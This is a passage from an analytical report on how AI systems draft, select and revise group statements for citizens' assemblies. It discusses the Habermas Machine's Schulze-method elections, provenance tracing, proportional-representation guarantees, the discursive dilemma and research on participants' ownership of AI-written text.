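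Coverage also takes more work to measure than support. To measure support, a checker can go through the ten claims, or a sample of them in a longer report. To measure coverage, someone first has to list the points in the transcript, which is much of the work the AI was supposed to save. Making the list also takes judgement. If the checker counts disabled access and delivery access as one missing point, the total falls to eleven and coverage rises to 64%, although the summary hasn't changed.

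Chwalisz and colleagues warn against handing a group an AI-written list of themes and presenting it as "what you said". Such a summary can be dangerous because it is easy to defend. In their example, members did say nearly everything in the summary, but they also said five other things that it left out.

### Reverse tracing

Reverse tracing starts from each member's contribution and shows them where it was used in the summary. In a simple version in the Traceable Text prototype, readers could hold down a key to highlight every source passage linked to the summary, leaving the unlinked passages unhighlighted. The two-way links in Zaghouani's blueprint would serve the same purpose.

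To do this reliably, a system needs to label each contribution at the start and keep the label attached through transcription, splitting, grouping and writing. One of the six could then look up her remark and see that the software had transcribed it correctly, filed it under "access to shops" and left it out of the summary. She would know that her point was dropped at the writing stage. If the transcript had her saying "can lose the bays", she would know that the error was in the transcription.

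This also makes coverage easier to check, because each member only has to look up their own contributions instead of reading the whole transcript. If all 40 did so, together they would check every contribution. In practice some will not bother, and the people who found it hardest to speak up may also be the least likely to complain.

Polis has no such system, and Gelauff notes that participants receive no feedback on whether moderators accepted or rejected their statement. In the 112 conversations that could be classified by how many statements they admitted, moderators rejected about 45% of the statements that participants submitted. A few very large conversations raise that figure, and the typical conversation had a much lower rate. Some rejected ideas may have survived in other words, because an organiser who wants to fix a typo has to reject the original and submit a new version, and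 the data contain no link between the two. Gelauff found signs of such replacements in 26 of the 70 conversations where organisers added statements midway, and recommends that platforms record where each statement came from.

A trace can also mislead members into thinking that the summary represents them. A member who said "I'd back it if disabled drivers keep their bays" might find her remark linked to "Members broadly favour removing city-centre parking". The system would count her contribution as used, even though the summary had dropped her condition. She has to read the sentence and judge whether it represents her. Tracing also raises a privacy problem, because the system has to know who said what. It could give each member a private code, but at a small table the others may recognise the speaker anyway.

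A member who finds a problem then needs a way to challenge it. Garetto's map lets readers contest a keyword or a grouping where they come across it. The task that tested this asked participants to recognise the AI's contributions and work out how to respond if they disagreed, and two of the ten only partly completed it. Garetto acknowledges that a challenge corrects nothing unless it feeds back into the grouping, and recommends that when it doesn't, the interface tell people they are "recording a challenge".

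## How an AI selects one statement for a group

An explanation of a group statement has to cover how the AI chose it, because the AI may have written many drafts and discarded most of them. A provenance link can show what a sentence in the statement is based on, but not why members are reading this statement instead of another.

The Habermas Machine chooses a group statement by simulating an election among its own drafts. Researchers at Google DeepMind built it and named it after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions would reach agreement. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker et al., 2024) describes the system and reports experiments with 5,734 people in the UK, mostly in groups of about five.

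### How the Habermas Machine works

The machine produces a statement in four steps:

1. Each member privately writes a short opinion on a question such as "Should we lower the voting age to 16?" In the experiments, people had five minutes and wrote 65 words on average.
2. A language model reads all the opinions and drafts 16 candidate statements.
3. A second, much smaller model produces a predicted ranking for each member, which is its guess at the order in which that person would rank the drafts.
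4. A voting rule called the Schulze method combines the predicted rankings and picks a winner.

The researchers trained the drafting model on group statements that earlier participants had rated highly, and the predicting model on rankings that earlier participants had given. The predicting model reads a member's opinion alongside a draft and gives the draft a score. Training fits these scores to a formula called the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that a member prefers draft X to draft Y depends only on the gap between their scores:

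chance of preferring X = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(score of Y − score of X))

If the scores are equal, the chance is 50%. It is about 73% if X scores one point higher and about 95% if X scores three points higher. The simulated election then uses only the order of the scores, so a preference near 50% counts as much as one that is almost certain.

In the main experiments, the machine ran its simulated election several times. Members then ranked the winning drafts themselves, without seeing the drafts that had lost. The Schulze method picked the group's favourite from the members' rankings, and members could criticise it in writing before the machine revised it.

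### The comparison with human mediators

For the main comparison, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues recruited 75 groups of six and randomly made one person in each group the mediator. The mediators received training in writing group statements and could earn a bonus of up to about half their base pay. The other members then compared the mediator's statement with one from the machine. They preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time and the mediator's 44%.

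The machine's statements were longer than the human mediators' (126 words against 105), and people tended to rate longer statements more highly. Members still endorsed the machine's statements more strongly after the researchers corrected for length. But the mediators were ordinary participants with some training, so the result does not show that the machine would outperform a professional facilitator.

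People can also prefer a statement without finding it more faithful. A separate panel of 155 people rated the machine's statements as clearer, more informative and better at capturing the majority view, but its ratings did not differ significantly on whether the statements fairly summarised the opinions or included the minority view.

The researchers tested for bias against minorities in another way. They used text embeddings to place every opinion and statement on a line from "agree" to "disagree", then estimated how much the minority's opinions had moved each statement towards their side. Minorities made up 29% of their groups on average, and their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements. This is good evidence that the machine did not simply repeat the majority position. It is weaker evidence that the statements kept the minority's specific points, because a mildly worded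 statement in favour of removing parking could have a fair position on the line and still omit disabled access.

Groups were also less divided afterwards. Agreement, measured as the gap between the percentages of members on each side of a question, rose by about eight percentage points on average. Groups whose members only read and rated one another's opinions showed no such change. In an exploratory analysis, groups converged similarly in rounds that the human mediator had won, so the effect may come from having a mediator of either kind.

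In a further test, 200 people chosen to represent the UK population took part in three weekly online sessions. Endorsement levels were similar, and agreement rose again. The researchers call this a virtual citizens' assembly, although it left out the expert evidence that such assemblies normally hear.

### The simulated election did most of the work

To find out which parts of the machine mattered, the researchers ran ablation tests, removing a part and measuring how much worse the results became. In *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, a follow-up by many of the same researchers, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) report that the simulated election contributed most to producing statements that groups endorsed highly. Predicting what people would accept and choosing a statement accordingly mattered more than the special training in writing.

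The method therefore depends on the quality of its predictions. The small predicting model did better than Gemini 1.5 Pro, a much larger general-purpose model. The follow-up attributes this to the small model's training on real people's rankings. Gemini 1.5 Pro dates from 2024, and current models might well do better. Even so, a commissioner who replaces the Habermas Machine with a single request to a chatbot would leave out the part that was most useful in the ablation tests.

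### A Schulze count with nine people

Suppose that nine members of the parking assembly use a system of this kind, and that there are only three drafts:

- A: Remove all the parking.
- B: Remove the parking but keep reserved bays for disabled drivers.
- C: Keep all the parking.

Two of the nine wrote that they want the parking to stay and that "the same rule should apply to everyone". The model predicts from this that they oppose reserved bays and would rank B last. In fact, they want the city to keep as much parking as possible, so they prefer B to A.

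| Members | Predicted ranking | Real ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Four | A, B, C | A, B, C |
| Three | B, C, A | B, C, A |
| Two | C, A, B | C, B, A |

The Schulze method starts by comparing the drafts in pairs. In the predicted rankings, A beats B by 6–3, B beats C by 7–2 and C beats A by 5–4. This is a cycle, so whichever draft wins, a majority would prefer a different one.

*The Schulze Method of Voting* (Schulze, 2018) resolves such cycles by comparing paths, which are chains of pairwise comparisons. A path is as strong as its weakest link. B loses to A directly, but the path from B to A through C has links of 7 and 5 votes, so its strength is 5. For each pair of drafts, the method finds the strongest path in each direction and favours the draft with the stronger path to the other.

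| Pair | Strongest path one way | Strongest path the other way | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | A to B: 6 | B to C to A: 5 (weakest of 7 and 5) | A |
| A and C | A to B to C: 6 (weakest of 6 and 7) | C to A: 5 | A |
| B and C | B to C: 7 | C to A to B: 5 (weakest of 5 and 6) | B |

A wins because it is ahead of both rivals. If the rankings are right, a simple reason to accept this result is that choosing A goes against five people who would rather have C, while choosing B would go against six and choosing C against seven.

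But the predicted rankings are wrong. In the real rankings, B beats A by 5–4 and C by 7–2, so B wins without any need for paths. The model correctly predicted all nine people's first choices but swapped the second and third choices of two people. As a result, the selected statement is one that five of the nine like least, and it leaves out the reserved bays. If the model had made only one of these swaps, the simulated count would have ended in a tie between A and B.

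### What can be explained

Organisers can explain the voting rule in full, and anyone who has the rankings can repeat the count above by hand. Schulze reports that more than 200 organisations use the method, including the Wikimedia Foundation, and that researchers have verified it with Coq, software that checks mathematical proofs. A member may still prefer a different rule, but they would know what procedure they were disagreeing with.

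The predicted rankings are harder to explain. *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements* (Revel and Pénigaud, 2025) calls this kind of prediction "uninterpretable" and warns against using such systems for binding decisions. Nobody can point to the step at which the model misunderstood "the same rule should apply to everyone". Organisers can, however, ask people to rank the same drafts themselves and compare their rankings with the predictions. In the parking example, this would reveal the two errors at once.

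Tessler, Evans and colleagues argue that the predictions should be equally accurate for everyone, so a good average result in such a comparison would not be enough. They warn that a model may misjudge people who struggle to put their views into words or who do not write in standard English. Such errors would be like giving only some voters a confusing ballot paper. Their suggested remedies include accounting for uncertainty in the predictions instead of forcing a single guess, and showing members their predicted rankings so they can correct them.

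The members' real vote also offers some protection, but only among the drafts they see. If the machine showed the nine members A and C and withheld B, they would choose C by 5–4 without knowing that a more popular option existed.

The drafting is the hardest part to explain. Organisers can publish the model's instructions and the opinions it read, and examine the drafts afterwards, but they cannot reliably explain why it wrote these 16 drafts and not others. The system has no rule that every sizeable group's position must appear in at least one draft. According to Tessler, Evans and colleagues, the system only prevented the model from proposing exactly the same statement more than once.

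Statements become harder to check as groups grow, and Tessler, Evans and colleagues note that people find it difficult to judge one that combines 1,000 opinions. They propose dividing 1,000 residents into 100 tables of ten, finding a statement for each table, merging these statements ten at a time, and then merging the ten results. Members could inspect the statements at every level. This is still only a proposal, and a point that few people raise would have to be kept in all three rounds to reach the final statement.

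### The power of whoever writes the drafts

Whoever writes the drafts decides which outcomes are possible. In the example, the same nine people could end up with any of the three statements. B wins if it is drafted and the model predicts every ranking correctly. A wins if the model gets two people's rankings wrong. C wins if nobody drafts a compromise like B, even if the model predicts every ranking correctly.

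Ordinary votes also limit people to the options they are given. In the 2016 Brexit referendum, for example, voters could not choose an intermediate option because none was on the ballot (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023, *Generative Social Choice*). A language model can widen the choice by writing compromises that nobody had proposed. But the Habermas Machine's losing drafts, unlike the options on a referendum ballot, stay hidden unless organisers publish them.

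The Schulze method gives partial protection. It has a property called independence of clones, which means that adding near-copies of a draft does not split that draft's support or give it an advantage. If a model wrote "remove all the parking" in 14 slightly different ways, that position would not become more likely to win. However, the method cannot select a position that is missing from all the drafts.

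*Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (2025) describes software that writes a statement token by token (a token is a word or part of one) and searches for the wording that best serves the least satisfied member. In tests, this improved the result for that member compared with methods that did not search in this way. The software still relies on a language model to predict how each member would score the wording, and those predictions can still be wrong.

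On *Habermolt*, the platform where AI delegates deliberate for absent people, any delegate can read all the opinions and add a draft if it judges that an important position is missing. The delegates then rank the drafts, and the platform uses the Schulze method to pick a winner. When a draft arrives late, the software places it in the middle of every existing ranking until the delegates reconsider, so some of the votes are placeholders.

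The researchers behind the platform compared ten ways of producing a statement, using opinions from ten real deliberations. Two language models, acting as judges, estimated how often a delegate's user would find each method's statement more representative than one written by a single model given a plain request. They also rated from 1 to 5 how easily a policymaker could act on the statement. The table shows four of the methods, with a slash separating the two judges' results.

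| Method | Judged more representative than a plain request | Ease of acting on it (1–5) |
|---|---|---|
| Delegates write and rank drafts; Schulze picks | 62% / 93% | 2.2 / 1.5 |
| Same drafts and rankings; Bradley–Terry picks | 57% / 88% | 2.3 / 1.6 |
| One model writes the drafts; delegates rank; Bradley–Terry picks | 24% / 36% | 2.3 / 1.8 |
| One model writes a single statement and is told to be specific | 26% / 87% | 3.9 / 2.9 |

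Changing the voting rule made little difference (rows one and two). The much lower figures in row three suggest that who writes the drafts matters more, although the drafting process also differed, with the delegates adding and ranking their drafts over several weeks and the single model writing all of its drafts at once. Row four suggests a conflict between writing something everyone recognises and something a council could carry out. But the two judges disagreed completely about how representative that statement was, and no human participant rated any of the statements.

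### A guarantee of proportional representation

Fish and colleagues introduced generative social choice, which produces several statements instead of asking members to trust one. The statements may contradict one another, so the method avoids the objection that a single statement hides disagreement. It also comes with a mathematical proof that sizeable groups of members will not be ignored.

Suppose a 40-member assembly wants five statements, each representing eight people. The software scores a candidate statement by the lowest rating its eight strongest supporters would give it, and searches for the statement with the highest score. It adds this statement to the list, sets the eight supporters aside and repeats the search with the other 32. After five rounds, it has matched every member with a statement.

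Fish and colleagues prove that the result satisfies a condition they call balanced justified representation. With n people and k statements, the condition means that there is no group of at least n/k people who all rate some other statement at or above a certain level and all rate the statements they were matched with below that level.

Whether a group has this protection depends on the length of the list. With five statements, a group needs eight people, so the six members who care about disabled access would have no guarantee on their own. With seven statements, the threshold falls to 40/7, or about 5.7, so six people are enough. Even then, the condition ensures only that at least one of the six gets a statement they rate highly enough.

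The proof assumes that the language model can perfectly predict how any person would rate any statement and find the best possible statement for a given set of people. No model can do either perfectly, so Fish and colleagues tested how close GPT-4o, a leading model in 2024, could come.

For the first task, 100 US residents answered survey questions about abortion policy in their own words and rated five example statements on a scale from 0 to 6. GPT-4o then predicted each rating from the person's other answers. Its predictions were off by 0.93 points on average. When two real ratings differed, it put them in the right order 86.7% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

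GPT-4o was weaker at the second task. It could write a good statement for people who largely agreed, but it struggled to identify those people. Clustering software therefore found the like-minded groups, and GPT-4o only wrote statements for them.

The researchers then produced five statements from the 100 people's answers and showed them to a new sample of 100. They matched 20 people to each statement in the way that gave the highest average rating, and 84 of the 100 felt their statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally". This is a strong result on a divisive subject. However, when the researchers simply gave GPT-4o all the answers and asked for five statements, the figure was 78 out of 100, and with a sample of this size the difference could be due to chance.

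The researchers also looked for groups with a justified complaint about either list, using the statements in the other list as alternatives. The largest group that preferred an alternative in the required way had five people when the researchers tested their own list and nine when they tested GPT-4o's. A justified complaint needed 20 people, so neither list failed this test, though other statements might reveal a failure.

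### When the model makes mistakes

*Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation* (Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia, 2025) shows how much the model's prediction errors can weaken the guarantee. If each predicted rating can be wrong by up to β points, a protected group may get statements up to 2β points below the level it could otherwise claim. The paper proves that no method can guarantee a smaller loss.

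If the model drafts weak statements, a group must be larger to have the guarantee. When the model's statements attract only 80% of the supporters that the best possible statements would, the group must be 1/0.8, or 1.25, times as large. In the 40-member assembly with five statements of equal length, the threshold would rise from eight people to ten.

These results show what organisers would need to know about a model, but not that any particular model meets the standard. Fish and colleagues measured an average error of 0.93, which cannot serve as β because β is the largest possible error. A model could predict most people's ratings very well and still be badly wrong about a few.

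Boehmer and colleagues also built a system, PROSE, which divides a fixed number of words among the statements so that larger groups get more space. One test used comments from 41 participants in the Polis consultation in Bowling Green. The researchers looked for failures by checking 100 alternative statements against the finished list. Five of them revealed a group with a justified complaint, compared with 13 for the best of four simpler methods. On three sets of drug reviews, the number for PROSE was between 10 and 19. Because the researchers could not ask the original writers, GPT-4o supplied the ratings behind all of these figures, using different instructions from those PROSE used.

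Fish and colleagues propose a safeguard for high-stakes decisions, which they call "trust, but verify". Members vote on the AI's list alongside statements that other members have written, and the group adopts the list only if none of those statements reveals a justified complaint. One of the six could write "Remove the parking but keep the reserved bays", and real votes would show whether enough people preferred that statement to the ones the AI had given them to justify a complaint.

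## Whether a group can give reasons for a statement it did not write

Suppose the 40 members of the parking assembly adopt an AI's draft: "Remove the parking but keep reserved bays for disabled drivers." A shopkeeper who expects to lose customers asks a member why the city should do this. The member could truthfully answer, "Because we voted for it," but that would give her no reason to accept the plan.

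Theories of deliberative democracy require a better answer. In *What Deliberative Democracy Means*, an introduction to the idea, the first and most important characteristic is that people must give one another reasons for the laws they would impose. Habermas takes a similar view, which Revel and Pénigaud describe as holding that legitimate outcomes are those acceptable for reasons that the people bound by them "would or could endorse as their own". The member therefore owes the shopkeeper a reason that someone in her position could accept, even if she still disagrees.

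It is less clear whether the members must agree on that reason. Christian List's *The Discursive Dilemma and Public Reason* (2006) compares two extreme positions. On the "minimal liberal" account, a group decides only what to do, and its members keep their reasons private. On the "comprehensive deliberative" account, the group also decides publicly on its reasons. List gives the example of a vote to protect a natural habitat. If the official reason were respect for God's creation, an atheist who was happy to protect the habitat might object. But without any agreed reasons, the decision might express only a passing mood of the majority. List places John Rawls's account of public reason between the two extremes.

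If an AI-written statement adds "because fairness requires it", it commits the assembly to a reason that some supporters of the bays may reject. If it leaves reasons out, members have no agreed reason to give the shopkeeper. A commissioner who wants reasons in the text should therefore let members vote on those reasons as well as on the proposal.

### Endorsing, explaining and justifying

A member endorses the parking statement by voting for it. She can explain it if she can tell the shopkeeper which streets it covers, who may use the bays and what objections the assembly heard. To justify it, she has to say why the city should adopt it and respond to the worry about lost customers.

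Being able to explain a statement is different from endorsing it. A facilitator who dislikes a plan may explain it very well, and a tired member may endorse it at the end of a long day without being able to explain it. The Habermas Machine experiments measured endorsement, which is weak evidence that members could have justified the winning statement to anyone else.

It also matters when a reason appeared. The six members who raised disabled access gave a reason for the bays before anyone drafted the statement. Suppose that after the vote, another member realises that the bays would also give ambulances somewhere to stop. This may be an excellent reason to keep them, and she can fairly offer it to the shopkeeper, but it cannot show that the statement represents what the assembly thought, because it played no part in the discussion. If the model had added the bays with no basis in the discussion,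 every reason members gave for them would have the same limitation.

### Defending views that people never held

People are good at finding reasons for a view after the fact. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) asked 160 people in a park to rate their agreement with 12 moral statements on a scale from 1 to 9. The researchers then asked them to read some of the statements aloud and explain their ratings, but a trick with a glued slip of paper had reversed two of the statements. Someone who had agreed that large-scale government monitoring of email should be forbidden now seemed to have agreed that it should be permitted.

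Participants accepted about half of the reversals, and 69% of participants missed at least one. Many gave coherent arguments for the opposite of their original view. People with stronger opinions on a statement noticed its reversal more often, but they still missed almost a third of the reversals where they had chosen 1 or 9.

The effect extends to party politics. During a Swedish general election, Hall, Strandberg and colleagues (2013), in *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong*, altered people's answers on issues that divided the two main coalitions. Participants detected no more than 22% of the changes. *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions* (Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues, 2017), a study in Argentina, suggests that the original opinion leaves some trace. People were less confident about altered answers even when they had not noticed the change,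 and their voting intentions stayed the same, whereas those of the Swedish participants had shifted.

*Depolarizing American voters* describes a manipulation closer to a consensus summary. Researchers gave participants false feedback that they were open-minded about the competing candidates, and the participants came to see themselves that way, at least briefly. A summary that exaggerated a group's common ground might affect the group's members similarly, though the experiment did not test this.

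In *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026), fifty people recruited online repeatedly chose the better of two AI-written responses and gave reasons for some of their choices. Four times, the page showed each participant the response they had rejected and told them they had selected it. Participants noticed 9% of these swaps. Some then praised details that appeared only in the rejected text, while others gave reasons that fitted their original choice. The participants had little at stake, so members of an assembly might notice more swaps when the text concerned their own city.

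These experiments deliberately deceived participants, and all of them tested individuals. In a group, someone might notice that a speaker's position had changed, or the others might go along with the text and make a mistake harder to catch. Even so, the results suggest that organisers should not treat a fluent defence of a statement as proof that it represents the speaker. They could better check this by collecting members' reasons before showing them a draft and comparing these with the reasons members give afterwards. The Habermas Machine already asks for written opinions at the start, so its users could make this comparison.

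### Three members and a bus lane

A group may lack a shared reason even when every member remembers what they think. Suppose three people are considering a bus lane, and each will support it only if it is both affordable and effective.

| Member | Is it affordable? | Is it effective? | Supports the lane? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amira | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Carol | No | Yes | No |
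| Majority | Yes, 2–1 | Yes, 2–1 | No, 2–1 |

All three are consistent, but the group is not, because it accepts both conditions for the bus lane and rejects the lane. Pettit (2001), in *Deliberative Democracy and the Discursive Dilemma*, describes the same pattern among three workers deciding whether to give up a pay rise for a safety measure. He calls it the discursive dilemma.

It is a dilemma because two reasonable ways to decide give opposite results. If the members vote on the lane itself, they reject it, despite their majority views on cost and effectiveness. If they vote on those two conditions and derive the decision from the results, they approve a lane that two of the three oppose. Pettit favours making the group's views consistent where possible, even though this can mean overriding the majority on the final question.

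Suppose the group votes against the lane and a council officer asks why. Ben would say that the lane won't work, but most members think it will. Carol would say that the city can't afford it, but most members think it can. Each opponent has a reason, but the group doesn't share either. This would be true even if the members had written every word of their decision themselves.

A fluent summary can hide the problem. "Members found the bus lane affordable and effective" reports two majority views, and provenance links could connect both to real remarks, but the council would probably conclude, wrongly, that the group wanted the lane. "Members rejected the lane over doubts about its cost and effectiveness" gives the correct result but suggests that most members had both doubts, when one member doubted the cost and another doubted the effectiveness. An accurate summary would be: "Two of the three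 members think the lane is affordable, and two think it is effective. Only one thinks it is both, so the other two oppose it, for different reasons."

The same thing can happen in a group of any size. In a 40-member assembly, 14 people might think the lane both affordable and effective, 13 only affordable and 13 only effective. A list of themes would show that 27 of the 40 consider it affordable and 27 consider it effective, while 26 oppose it. Polis could give the same impression, because it scores each statement separately. The software has to check how each person's answers fit together to detect the conflict.

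Members who know about the conflict can try to resolve it. Pettit points out that a group may keep its conclusion and revise one of its premises. Carol could show Ben her figures, and if he came to agree that the lane was too expensive, a majority would share a reason for rejecting it. Members who saw only the summary that left out the conflict would not know they had anything left to discuss.

A group can agree unanimously on a proposal but not on any reason for it. In one version of List's habitat example, all the legislators want to protect the site, but a majority rejects each proposed reason. If a model added "for its natural beauty" to the decision, it would attribute to the group a reason that most of the legislators had rejected. It would be safer to report the unanimous decision, then list each reason and how many people gave it.

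### The objection to agreement as a goal

A system designed to find agreement might avoid the bus lane and offer "The city needs better bus services", which all three members could endorse. Volpe, in *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?* (2025), accepts that AI can help deliberation but questions what kind of agreement consensus-generating machines produce, whether they include different moral views, and what idea of rationality they assume.

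Palomo Hernández, in *Towards Automating Deliberation?* (2025), argues that the Habermas Machine is based on a misreading of the philosopher it is named after. For Habermas, people who exchange reasons must be open to agreement but need not reach it, and he calls consensus "unattainable". A good discussion can therefore end with the members still divided. But the machine has to produce a winning statement, and Palomo Hernández objects that this makes agreement a condition of success. He also points out that members never argue with one another.

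The first problem looks easier to fix. Revel and Pénigaud note that organisers could instruct the machine to set out disagreements instead, although its training on highly rated statements might still favour agreeable wording. The lack of argument between members is a more fundamental problem. Organisers could hold a meeting before or after using the machine, but members would then learn to defend their position mainly in the meeting.

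*Why AI Technosolutionism Harms Democracy and Deliberation* (Oleart and Palomo Hernández, 2025) makes a broader objection, which it calls depoliticisation. It argues that AI mediation treats political conflict as a technical problem of cost and scale, and that people take part as separate individuals, without the parties, trade unions and social movements that could organise them and keep up pressure on a government afterwards. In the bus lane example, disagreement over what is "affordable" may be a dispute about who should pay. A bus drivers' union would probably raise that dispute, but a statement acceptable to everyone might omit it.

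This criticism applies to citizens' assemblies in general, so a more accurate or explainable summary would not answer it. The criticism also depends on what politics should be like. *Depoliticizing Democracy* (Pettit, 2004) describes a widely accepted ideal in which arguments matter more than the numbers behind each interest group, but notes that the ideal's deliberative and democratic parts often conflict.

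### Whether members feel that the text is theirs

Some facilitators report that AI summaries distance people from their own discussion. Chwalisz and colleagues quote Zakia Elvang of the Danish organisation We Do Democracy, who warns of a "layer of plastic wrap" between participants and what they produced. Another facilitator called grouping ideas into themes "the heart of the process", and others described an "instant lacklustreness" when AI took over this work. These are the impressions of experienced people, and nobody measured the change they describe.

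Shutaro Aoyama worries that people may too readily accept an AI's words as their own. He helped develop Cartographer, a tool that asks individuals questions to help them reflect on their values. In a passage quoted by Chwalisz and colleagues, he calls its possible failure "ventriloquism with good UX" (user experience). The system would make someone's thoughts more coherent than they were and return them as if they were self-expression. Aoyama was writing about a tool for one person, but a group statement could carry the same risk, because each member may assume that the unfamiliar parts came from someone else.

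A related feeling is psychological ownership, the sense that something is "mine". *Vibe Interventions* (2026) notes that it can develop through control, close knowledge and personal effort, and that people may claim authorship of an AI's text without feeling that it is theirs. The paper also cites an earlier finding that people felt more ownership of generated text when they had more influence over it, but not when the system only personalised it. If this carries over to groups, a statement tailored to members' predicted preferences would not feel like their own unless they could also change it.

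Whether the person or the AI writes first also seems to matter. In *PeerPen* (2026), a study of AI help with writing mental health support messages, several people who edited the system's text felt like proofreaders. One of them thought it would have worked better for the person to write first and the AI to refine the result. Similarly, *Interaction Techniques that Encourage Longer Prompts Can Improve Psychological Ownership* (2025) found that people felt more ownership of AI-written stories when they had written longer instructions.

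Feeling ownership of a text may affect what people can say about it and whether they act on it. In *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots* (2026), people felt less ownership when they wrote with ChatGPT than when they wrote alone or used versions designed to slow them down. Some of them defined ownership partly as being able to explain or defend the text. *Optimized but Unowned* (2026) found that people felt less ownership of personal goals written by an AI, and that those who felt more ownership at the start were more likely to have acted on their goals two weeks later. An assembly that wants its members to argue for its recommendations in public would therefore have reason to care whether they feel ownership of them.

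All of these studies tested individuals, and a search found no experiments on groups' ownership of AI-written statements. The results may not transfer directly to groups. Someone writing alone can produce the whole text, but a member of a 40-person assembly will see few of her own words in the final statement even if a human writes it. Using AI could therefore reduce ownership less in a group.

### Human rapporteurs and the case for AI drafts

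Groups often adopt texts that most of their members did not write. For example, a rapporteur may write up a discussion and draft its conclusions for everyone else. Oleart and Palomo Hernández describe how this worked in the European Citizens' Panels, which the European Commission organises. Facilitators recorded and categorised what people said, and the organising team combined proposals from different groups into the final set for a vote. If members could not give reasons for a text because someone else drafted it, these panels would have had the same problem without AI.

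One advantage of a human rapporteur is that members can ask her why she left something out. She may give an explanation that she made up afterwards, as people did in the choice experiments, but she was in the room and is answerable for the text. A model can also give an explanation on request, but organisers cannot rely on it to describe how the model produced the draft.

Being free to reject an AI draft protects a group only if its members understand what they are voting on and have a workable alternative. According to Zaghouani, criticisms of AI mediation share the view that members must be able to trace, contest and reshape how a text represents them, not only endorse it. In the bus lane example, "The city needs better bus services" would pass a yes-or-no vote 3–0 but leave the disagreement unresolved.

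The most positive argument for an AI draft is that it may put into words what people were struggling to say. A member with little experience of public speaking might read the sentence about reserved bays and think, "Yes, that's what I meant." Indirect evidence suggests that such a text could feel like her own. *Ownership in AI-Assisted Everyday Tasks* (2026) surveyed people, most of them heavy AI users. When they described a task they felt strong ownership of, 42% said they could definitely have done it without AI, compared with 63% for a task they felt little ownership of. This may be because people use AI for ambitious projects they already care about, but the result shows that people can need help with a task and still feel it is their own.

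A member who recognises her view in a sentence of the draft still has to answer a few questions about it. If she can say what the sentence means, connect it to something she thought before reading it and answer the shopkeeper's objection, the draft has probably helped her to express a view. If she can only repeat the wording, Aoyama's worry applies.

### A compass for the group

Revel and Pénigaud question whether there is a single group view for any statement to capture. They argue that the collective will is indeterminate, partly because reasonable methods of finding it can disagree. In one of their examples, seven people rank three options:

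| Voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four | A | B | C |
| Two | B | C | A |
| One | C | B | A |

If the option with the most first choices wins, the group chooses A. If each first choice earns two points and each second choice one, B wins by nine points to eight. People's preferences also depend on how they are asked. A secret ballot protects voters from pressure, while a public one makes them answer for their choice, and the two can produce different results.

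Revel and Pénigaud conclude that AI-written statements should serve as compasses, which can show a group roughly where it stands and suggest directions to explore but should not settle which way it goes. Members should therefore treat a statement as a fallible interpretation that they can dispute. Summaries are still not all equally valid, because a good one has to respond to what people think.

Revel and Pénigaud take from Habermas a distinction between a "context of discovery" and a "context of justification". The first is informal public discussion, where people find problems and reasons without having to decide anything. Parliaments, courts and other formal institutions belong to the second, where officials make binding decisions and account for them publicly. A group that uses an AI statement for discovery does not need to defend it fully, because its purpose is to start or improve an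 argument. If a council adopts the statement as policy, the council has to justify it.

Indeterminacy alone does not rule out binding uses, since an election result also depends on the counting rule and still decides who governs. The stronger argument against them is that voters cannot hold a model accountable by questioning it and removing it at the next election, as they can with a council. Revel and Pénigaud's proposal, an AI Reflector, would prompt people to reconsider their opinions and then have a language model summarise those opinions. They rate it as less interpretable than the Habermas Machine. That lower interpretability is easier to accept if nobody treats the Reflector's output as a decision.

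They also warn against using AI statements to rationalise political decisions after the fact. A council that had already decided to remove the parking could commission a consultation, receive a well-written statement in favour and present it as the residents' reasons. Residents might repeat those reasons sincerely. To find out whether the statement had influenced the decision, they would need to know when the council decided.

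## Revising a group statement through criticism and editing

An AI-written statement may misinterpret what a group thinks, so members need a way to change it. The Habermas Machine has a critique round, in which members criticise a draft in writing and the AI rewrites it in response.

### How the critique round works

The round begins after members have ranked the first drafts and the Schulze method has picked a winner. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues ran it in five steps:

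1. Each member reads the winning statement and privately writes a short critique of it.
2. The drafting model receives all the critiques, along with the members' original opinions and the winning statement, and writes new candidates.
3. The machine repeats its simulated elections to pick the revised drafts that members will see, now predicting each member's ranking from their critique as well as their opinion.
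4. Members rate and rank these drafts, which decides the winner as before.
5. Each member says whether they prefer the first winning statement or the revised one.

The process took about 15 minutes per question, including the original opinions. In the last step, members compare two complete texts, so a member who likes one change and dislikes another cannot keep only the change they like. The process also has no step for explaining to members what the machine did with their critiques.

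In three groups of experiments, with 1,692 participants in total, people preferred the revised statement 68%, 64% and 66% of the time. They might have preferred it only because they had put work into it, so the researchers ran another test with 245 people. Everyone wrote critiques and then ranked several drafts, some of which came from a version of the machine that had not received the critiques. Participants ranked the drafts that used the critiques higher, even after the researchers corrected for length, so the critiques did improve the text in their view. The human mediators in the earlier comparison had no critique round, so the experiments do not show whether a person would have revised a statement equally well.

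### Extra weight for the minority

The first statements gave minority opinions a weight of 0.29, which matched minorities' average share of their groups. The weight rose to 0.36 in the revised statements. For example, if everyone in the minority wanted to keep all the parking (0 on a scale) and everyone in the majority wanted to remove it all (100), a typical first statement would be at 71 and a typical revised one at 64.

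Tessler, Bakker and colleagues suggest that the first statement appeals to the majority, which prompts the minority to criticise it. The shift in the revised statement corrects the first draft if those critiques raise something the draft overlooked. In that case, the six members who want reserved bays would be adding a missing condition, and the other 34 would still get most of what they wanted.

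Giving critics more weight in the revision distorts the result if every member's view should count equally, because the first statements already represented views in proportion. A member who writes "looks good to me" then loses influence just because the draft satisfied her. The revised text may also make the group seem more hesitant than it is.

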